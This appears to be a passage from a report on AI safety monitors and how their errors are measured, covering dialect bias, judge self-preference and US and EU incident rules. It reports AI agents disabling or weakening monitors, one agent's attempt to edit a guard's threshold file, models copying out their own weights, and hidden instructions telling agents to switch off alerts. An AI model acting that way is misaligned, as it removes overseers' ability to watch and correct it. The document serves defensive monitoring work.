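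Newer models may behave differently, but strict filters still make surprising mistakes. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a user was moved to a weaker model just for asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

### Letting defenders through

A sentence such as "I'm authorized to do this" is weak evidence for a guard model, because an attacker can type it too. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, suggests making authorization a signal from the system instead of text in the prompt. For example, a provider could verify a company's security team in advance and record a permission for its account in a database that the monitor can read but users cannot edit.

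Attackers would have good reason to steal an account with such permission. Thieves tested LiteLLM's stolen credentials on AI models. The provider can reduce the risk by making the permission narrow and temporary. Hugging Face's staff, for example, needed permission to have attack code explained, not to have new attack code written.

Advance approval helps only those who have applied for it. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, argues on the website of SANS, a security-training organisation, that an exception process is no substitute for a fallback model that the defenders have already tested. The same advice applies to a safety monitor's own engineers, because if they use a hosted model to study jailbreaks that got past their monitor, the model's filter may block them. But a small company may not have the hardware for a large local model and would have to rely on advance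 approval.

### Dialect bias in the classifiers of 2019

Hugging Face's staff knew that a guardrail had blocked them, and they could use another model. An ordinary user whose dialect triggers a filter often doesn't know that it blocked them and has no other model to use.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) documented this problem well before today's guard models. Sap, Card and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensive or abusive content. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its word choice. Among tweets that the human labellers had considered inoffensive, the first classifier wrongly marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. The second classifier wrongly marked 26% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

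Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

Some of the bias came from the labels. Labellers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect a tweet was probably in, or the likely race of its author. A classifier trained on the original labels learns the labellers' misreadings, and those misreadings would count as correct in a test set labelled by the same people. The 46% figure may be too low, because it leaves out harmless tweets that the labellers had wrongly called offensive.

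### Dialect bias in newer filters

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with prompts in standard American English and five other English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, interfered with about 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with 20% in standard English. Another filter, NSFW-T, had a rate of blocking harmless prompts that was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard English.

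The errors differed by filter and by dialect. LatentGuard flagged harmful prompts almost 19 points more often in African American English than in standard English, while a filter called OMod flagged them slightly less often. For Indian English the gaps were close to zero. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter is too strict with every dialect, or correct for all dialects with one adjustment.

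To test whether unusual spelling alone explained the filters' errors, the researchers used typing errors to change standard prompts by a similar amount. They concluded that dialect, rather than unfamiliar text in general, was responsible. Without the filters, the image generators treated the dialects much alike.

A guard may inherit bias from the foundation model it is built on. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research that found that filters for cleaning training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Reward models, which score a model's replies during training, were also about 4% less accurate on average with texts in this dialect.

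The same review describes models that made positive statements about African Americans when a prompt named the group, but negative judgments when only dialect suggested the group. A common test for bias swaps the name of one identity group for another in a sentence and compares the verdicts. A guard with this bias could pass that test and still flag far more messages from people who write in a dialect.

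*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined models that detect emotions in tweets. The best of them falsely detected anger and disgust more often in tweets written in African American English. A monitor that treats anger as a sign of harassment or a threat could make the same error, though the models studied were not guard models.

### How an average hides the problem

An overall false positive rate can hide a bad result for one group of users, as it can for one topic. Consider a service with 100,000 harmless messages, a tenth of them in a minority dialect:

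| Messages | Harmless messages | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority dialect | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |
| Minority dialect | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,900 | 1.9% |

The overall false-alarm rate of 1.9% is close to the majority's 1% because the majority sends most of the messages. Speakers of the minority dialect send a tenth of the messages but get more than half of the false alarms. If engineers halved the majority's rate to 0.5%, the overall rate would fall to 1.45%, and the dashboard would show an improvement even though the minority's rate had not changed.

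The remedy is to calculate false positive and miss rates separately for each group. A gap this large is easy to find because, among 200 harmless messages from each group, the monitor would flag about two from the majority and 20 from the minority. Smaller gaps require more messages, and reliably distinguishing 1% from 1.5% would take nearly 8,000 from each group.

Operators rarely know which dialect a user speaks, and guessing it for every account would create a sensitive database. They can test for unequal treatment without that data by having speakers of several dialects write the same set of requests in their own words, then comparing the filter's verdicts. Speakers of each dialect should also label its test messages, given what Sap and colleagues found about labellers. An operator whose users write in several languages needs separate tests for each, since a filter's results on dialects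 of English are little guide to its errors in Swahili or Tamil.

If the tests reveal a gap, the best fix is probably to add correctly labelled examples in that dialect to the training data. Raising the blocking threshold instead would weaken protection in every dialect.

### Do judge models favour their relatives?

A guard model may also be biased towards the system it watches. Some language models give higher marks to their own answers when grading, a tendency called self-preference bias. A guard with a similar bias might be too lenient with a foundation model from the same company.

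The evidence for self-preference is strong, but the effect varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' marks for their own answers with other judges' marks for the same answers. On one set of questions, judges' marks for their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' marks to 90% above them. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a positive bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some older Claude models, and a negative bias in the small model Llama 3 8B. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that every judge favoured itself to some degree.

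Preference for related models is less consistent. The 2026 study of image-and-text models found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings in which one model based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, judged another. *Play Favorites* found no family preference among Llama or Mistral models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges preferred models that behave like themselves, so choosing a guard from another company may not prevent favouritism if the two models have learned similar habits.

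*Who Judges Matters* warns that a simple comparison of marks mixes favouritism with real differences in quality, so researchers have to separate the two. If a judge gives its own answer 8 points and a rival's 7, its own answer may be better. If independent judges give the same two answers 7.5 and 7, only half a point of the gap looks like bias.

One suspected cause is familiarity. A model assigns a high probability to text that resembles what it would write, and this may lead the model to score that text higher. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists other possible causes, including a model's ability to recognise its own text.

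In most of these studies, models judged which answer was better, whereas a guard model decides whether a text or action is harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful examples may well remove much of the preference. Anthropic fine-tuned one of its guards from Claude Haiku 4.5 to watch other Claude models. The published tests show no sign that it favours them, but they did not compare it with a guard from another family. An operator could make that comparison by giving both guards the same harmful replies from several foundation models. If one guard misses 8% of the replies from its own family and 4% of equally harmful replies from others, while the second misses about the same share of each, the first probably has a bias.

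### What planted test cases can prove

To measure any of these errors, an operator has to check the monitor itself. Planted test cases are a good start. Easy cases are enough to show that the monitor still works, but measuring its miss rate requires a more realistic mixture, including cases it may get wrong.

A perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose the monitor catches all 300 harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would catch each case with a probability of 0.99, and all 300 with a probability of

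0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

A monitor that misses one harmful case in 100 would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. After a perfect score, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. On a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, that could mean up to 100 daily misses.

The limit on the miss rate is looser for each group than for the whole test. If the 300 cases are split equally among ten languages, each language has only 30, and a perfect score in one language is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%. An operator who wants to rule out a miss rate of 1% in every language needs about 3,000 cases in all.

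If engineers write all the planted cases in the same tidy style, the monitor may do well on them and badly on live traffic. Operators should therefore regularly replace some cases with new ones based on recent reports. They also need to keep a separate record of which cases are planted so that nobody suspends an account over a test.

### Reviewing what the monitor let through

Human review of random samples of live traffic can find errors that nobody thought to test for. Flagged items reveal false positives, but a team that reviews only alerts will never see a miss, because misses are among the items the monitor passed.

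Misses are hard to find by random sampling because they are rare among the requests the guard passes. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, 10,000 are harmful and the guard misses 500 of them, or about one in every 20,000 requests it passes. Someone who read 2,000 randomly chosen passed requests would have roughly a 10% chance of finding at least one miss.

Reviewers are more likely to find misses if they read more of the requests that scored just below the blocking threshold. Say 20,000 passed requests fall in this range, and they include 300 of the 500 misses. A random sample of 1,000 from the range would contain about 15 misses. Each sampled request represents 20 in the range, so the team would correctly estimate about 300 misses there. The other 200 misses got lower scores and are spread across nearly 10 million requests. The team should still read some of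 these low-scoring requests, because a miss among them may point to a whole category that the guard doesn't recognise.

Reviewers should give their verdict before they see the monitor's, since people tend to agree with one already on the screen. Some reviewers need to know the dialects and languages in the sample. The operator also has to limit who can read the sampled conversations and for how long, because most of them are private and harmless.

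### Telling drift from a fault

A monitor's accuracy can change even if nobody modifies it, for example when users adopt new slang, a game makes violent phrases popular, or the service opens in another country. Drift checks compare recent traffic with traffic from an earlier period, using figures such as the share of requests flagged, the distribution of scores and the number of successful appeals. They work best when the operator keeps separate figures for each language and type of customer, because a sharp rise in one small group barely changes the total.

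If the share of flagged requests in Portuguese rises from 1% to 3% in a week, the monitor or the traffic may have changed. To find out which, the operator can run a fixed set of old Portuguese requests through the monitor again. If their scores differ from before, something in the monitor has changed, perhaps a threshold or the software that prepares the text. If the scores are the same, the traffic has probably changed, and reviewers need to read a sample to learn whether users are sending more harmful requests or the guard is wrongly flagging new harmless ones.

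A stable flag rate is only weak reassurance, because the guard could start missing one kind of harm and wrongly flagging something else while the total stayed the same. Drift checks can help reviewers decide what to read, but they can't replace the reading.

### When two monitors make the same mistakes

A second monitor can catch some of what the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful requests will together miss only 0.25% (5% of 5%) only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second monitor is no more likely to miss a request because the first one missed it.

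The table assumes 10,000 harmful requests, of which each monitor misses 500:

| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 0.25% |
| 40% | 200 | 2% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 500 | 5% |

In practice, the errors are rarely independent. Some requests are hard for any guard to judge, and two guards may share a foundation model, labellers or a supplier of training examples.

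A second monitor should therefore differ from the first in as many of these respects as possible. It could use a model from another company and training data labelled by other people, or it could check an agent's actions with fixed rules while the first monitor reads the agent's text. The operator should then measure how often both monitors miss the same case, rather than assume this is rare. With 1,000 harmful test cases, independent monitors would both miss two or three. If both miss 20, their joint miss rate is around 2%, and the operator can use those 20 cases to find the weaknesses they share.

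Making the monitors more independent also increases wrongful blocks if the service blocks a request whenever either one flags it, because their false alarms overlap less. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages from speakers of the minority dialect. With independent errors, the pair would block 19% of those messages, compared with about 2% for the majority. Where a short delay is acceptable, the service can avoid this by sending the second monitor's flags to a human reviewer instead of blocking the messages.

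### Testing the monitor again when the watched model changes

Error rates measured on one foundation model may not hold for its successor. The new model may write in a different style, use other tools or do harmful things that the old one couldn't. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who replaced one model with the other without changing the monitor could end up with weaker protection, even though every file in the monitor would still match its approved hash.

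The operator therefore has to validate the monitor again before the new model goes live. Test cases made from user prompts remain useful, but those made from the old model's replies and actions do not represent the new model. Engineers need to collect examples from the new model, have people label them, and compare the monitor's miss and false positive rates for each group with the old figures. If the monitor missed 5% of the old model's harmful replies and misses 12% of the new one's, the operator can retrain the monitor, add a second one, or restrict what the new model may do until the miss rate falls. The same tests are necessary when a supplier updates a hosted model without changing its name, so operators should ask for notice or, where the supplier allows it, stay on a fixed version.

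## What the rules require: the US practices of October 2026 and the EU AI Act

Operators who retest their monitors, keep agents away from the logs and stop work when a monitor fails have mostly done so by choice. On 16 October 2026, the NSA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with two other US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document recommends all three practices, but following it is voluntary. EU law is binding, but it seldom mentions monitors, so operators have to work out which of its duties apply to them.

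### "Super intelligence" and control incidents

The US practices concern the agents that companies are training and testing now. They don't assume a machine cleverer than people, although their title may suggest one. A recent executive order, number 14434 according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), tells US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

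The central term is "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines it as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

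An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas an AI system causes a control incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The incident in which OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitor would fit the definition, provided nobody had told them to do it. The theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials would not fit, because people carried it out. A faulty update that merely crashed a monitor would not fit either, because no agent acted. But if agents kept working unmonitored after the crash, the operator could reasonably call it a near-miss.

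### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices | What they involve for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and staff | Limited permissions for agents, drills, outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Watching for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Checks on the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network |
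| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown and repair | Saved weights and logs, automatic stops |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment before a restart | Proof that the monitor and the stop mechanism work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Timelines and transcripts for others to learn from |

The agencies advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before use. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies would allow AI attackers only where one that strayed outside the test could not harm critical systems. That condition is sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test of agents' hacking skills.

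Operators should also treat everything the watched model writes as a possible attack on the monitor. This at least partly answers the objection Li and colleagues raised about monitors that read an agent's text. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the agencies favour using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, that can check one another.

The most specific advice is that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, as well as for misbehaviour by the agents. For a training run, the fail-closed policy is to stop whenever the monitor stops. This is easier to accept for a training run than for a public service, because a pause delays the work and costs money but doesn't leave customers waiting.

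After a shutdown, investigators need the model's weights, intermediate copies from training, the agents' working environments and tamper-resistant logs with reliable timestamps. The agencies also want operators to record rejected actions. A list of completed actions would not show, for example, that an agent had tried and failed ten times to open the monitor's log folder. The law firm Epstein Becker Green warns in National Law Review that keeping so much material may conflict with privacy and data-retention rules, and advises companies to resolve the conflict before an incident.

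Agents should not restart until the operator has confirmed that the monitors, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. One suggested test is to replay the incident and see whether the strengthened controls catch it.

If an incident happened during training, the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which avoids two mistakes that could make the model's behaviour worse. Suppose an agent switches off an alert and then completes its task. If the developers leave that attempt in the training data with its reward, they teach the model to switch off alerts. If they penalise only the attempts that the monitor flagged, the model may learn to avoid being flagged while still switching off alerts.

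### One monitor outage, stage by stage

Suppose a laboratory is training 200 coding agents, each issuing a command every two seconds. A guard model reviews the commands, and the monitor sends a status report every minute. At 2:00 a.m., the monitor stops because a certificate it needs expires.

**Prepare.** Weeks earlier, the laboratory put the monitor and its logs under accounts that the agents could not use. It decided to pause all agents if three status reports in a row failed to arrive, and rehearsed the pause. Senior managers reviewed the risks and approved the run.

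**Detect.** A separate program detects the third missing report at 2:03. By then the agents have issued about 18,000 commands that no guard model reviewed. The host machines and the network keep their own records, so the laboratory still knows what the commands were.

**Respond.** The agents pause automatically, and the system saves their weights, environments and logs. The investigators first have to establish whether an agent caused the outage, and they find evidence in the logs that the certificate did. They then run the 18,000 commands through a working copy of the guard model, which flags one, an agent's attempt at 2:02 to edit the threshold file. The operating system had blocked it. People confirm the finding, cross-check it with a model from another family, and look for similar attempts by the other agents.

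**Recover.** A new certificate would get the monitor running within minutes. Before restarting the agents, though, the laboratory rebuilds the affected environment from verified copies, sends planted test cases through the monitor, checks that the logs arrive and triggers the shutdown once as a test. It also makes sure that the attempted edit earns no reward in training. The managers record which risks remain and why they accept them.

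**Report.** The event harmed no outside system, so the laboratory has nobody to notify under practice 8. It can still report the event to NIST's and the NSA's super intelligence centres and publish what it learned. Calling this a near-miss is a matter of judgment. The edit failed, but with slightly wider permissions the agent would have changed the threshold while nobody was watching.

### Voluntary rules and their critics

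Operators face no penalty for ignoring the practices. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The lawyers making this forecast advise companies on such matters, but voluntary standards have often ended up in contracts. Congress may add firmer duties through a Senate bill, mentioned by The Vanguard USA, that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

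The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents on long tasks with little supervision, particularly agents that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. A hospital that buys an agent and a monitor can use the practices, but they were not written for its needs. It would probably find more relevant advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK had issued a few months earlier. That guidance recommends introducing agents in stages and reassessing them as threats change, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

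A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices neglect the victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the real number is above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

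This criticism is partly unfair, because practice 8 tells operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. But a notice can arrive too late to be much use. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened. A victim that keeps its logs for 90 days, which he describes as typical, would have had six days left to save the evidence.

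He also points out that the four recommended layers of monitoring leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other systems. The point is a good one, although he has an interest in making it because his company sells security services. When an agent uses a token to change a file at another company, that company's server records the change. The agent normally cannot edit that record, so it is useful evidence even if the operator's own monitor was down.

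The definition also excludes actions caused by an adversary. If a web page contains hidden instructions to switch off alerts and an agent obeys them, the agencies consider the action instructed. The same applies to an agent with a planted backdoor. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that an expert at BeyondTrust, another security vendor, considers this distinction hard to apply because investigators seldom know at first why an agent acted. They know which account it used, what the account allowed and what the agent did.

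A monitor's operator can manage this difficulty, because an agent that switches off alerts produces much the same log entries whether or not somebody tricked it. The operator can stop the agent, save the evidence and decide later which kind of incident it was. The definition matters more for statistics, because nobody will be able to compare companies' reports if each company classifies doubtful cases in its own way.

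NIST's plans partly meet these objections. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned update to the agency's general incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which could include the adversary-directed cases. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST is also considering new advice on logs.

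### Binding duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the models inside them separately. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a model's developer can comply. The separate Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software on the EU market.

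| Rule | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Code of practice | Companies that sign it | Upon signing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected hardware and software | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |

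These laws also bind companies outside the EU that sell there. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission has had the power to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. Violations of either article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies that provide high-risk systems.

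Article 15 requires providers to make a system resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their measures must deal with data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and "model poisoning", which means tampering with pre-trained components. Model poisoning would include a backdoor in the foundation model that a developer uses to build a guard.

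Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this, but does not specify whether the system should fail open or closed. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, although Article 15 does not require separate figures for each language or dialect. If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

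The cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers attacks by outsiders, which the US definition of a control incident excludes. The US practices are mainly about agents that weaken their own monitors without outside help. Such an agent is not obviously an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15, so a European regulator would probably have to treat its action as a fault within the system. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, which is the stage that the US practices address.

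### Does a monitor belong to the regulated system?

The Act has no separate category for safety monitors, so the answer depends on who supplies the monitor and what it protects.

Article 15 applies most clearly when a company sells a hiring assistant with a built-in guard model. The article covers the system as a whole, so the guard model, its thresholds and its training data should all fall under it. If another company supplies the guard model, Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the hiring assistant's provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

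The Act is less clear about what happens when the employer that bought the assistant adds its own monitor. The original provider never assessed that monitor and can hardly answer for it. As a user, the employer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and arranging human oversight. It takes on the provider's duties if its addition is a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The Act does not specify whether a filter that only blocks some outputs qualifies. A filter that wrongly rejected applications written in one dialect might well qualify.

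A guard model could also be a high-risk system itself. The Act, as adopted, defines a "safety component" as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. Many monitors fit that description, but a safety component is high-risk only in certain regulated products or in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply and road traffic, which leaves out a filter for an ordinary chatbot. For critical infrastructure, the Act's recitals (introductory notes) exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. It is less clear how the Act treats a monitor that stops both hackers and dangerous commands to a power station, although the word "solely" suggests that the exclusion would not cover it.

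The uncertainty is greater for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for "the model" and its physical infrastructure, and a separate guard model is neither. The guard is also unlikely to count as a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight per training token, so a guard with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 7 × 10^23, one fourteenth of the threshold.

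There are two reasons to think that Article 55 covers the monitor anyway. First, it separately requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as ways to do this. Under the code, such safeguards should withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks. Second, a recital on cybersecurity mentions the circumvention of safety measures. A provider that relied on a monitor to keep its model safe could therefore hardly argue that the monitor's failure was irrelevant.

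But the code's detailed security measures protect the regulated model, particularly from theft of its unreleased weights. They also cover insider threats, including models that try to copy out their own weights. The code does not clearly require the same protection for the guard model's weights or its threshold file. Signatories would be wise to provide it, since an altered threshold can undo a safeguard their risk assessment depends on.

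Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. When the code appeared, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### When a monitor is sold as software

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software that connects to a device or network. A company that sells a monitoring gateway for customers to install on their own servers is a manufacturer under this law. The Act does not cover a monitor that an AI company builds only for its own use, because the company never puts it on the market. It usually does not cover a filter offered only as a cloud service either, unless a product's manufacturer provides the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The manufacturers' duties apply to open-source software only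 if somebody supplies it commercially.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Event | First warning | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix is available |
| A severe incident affects the product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice |

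The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns of the event. The duty also covers products sold before the law took effect. Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code into a product, so an attack like those on LiteLLM in March and October 2026 would qualify if it hit a commercial gateway on the EU market. A faulty update could qualify even without an attacker if it damaged the product's ability to protect important functions.

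From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they must release security fixes separately from new features. They need a component inventory that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, a minimum that leaves out build tools such as Trivy. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

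The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A bug that lets requests skip the guard model clearly qualifies. A jailbreak is much less certain to qualify if the guard model runs correctly but misclassifies a harmful request. If every successful jailbreak counted, the manufacturer of a widely used guard might have to send a new warning every day, and the authorities would learn little from most of them. But excluding all jailbreaks would leave even a universal one that disabled the product's main function unreported. A manufacturer could reasonably use severity to decide, and report a jailbreak that works across many kinds of request once it has reliable evidence that attackers are using it.
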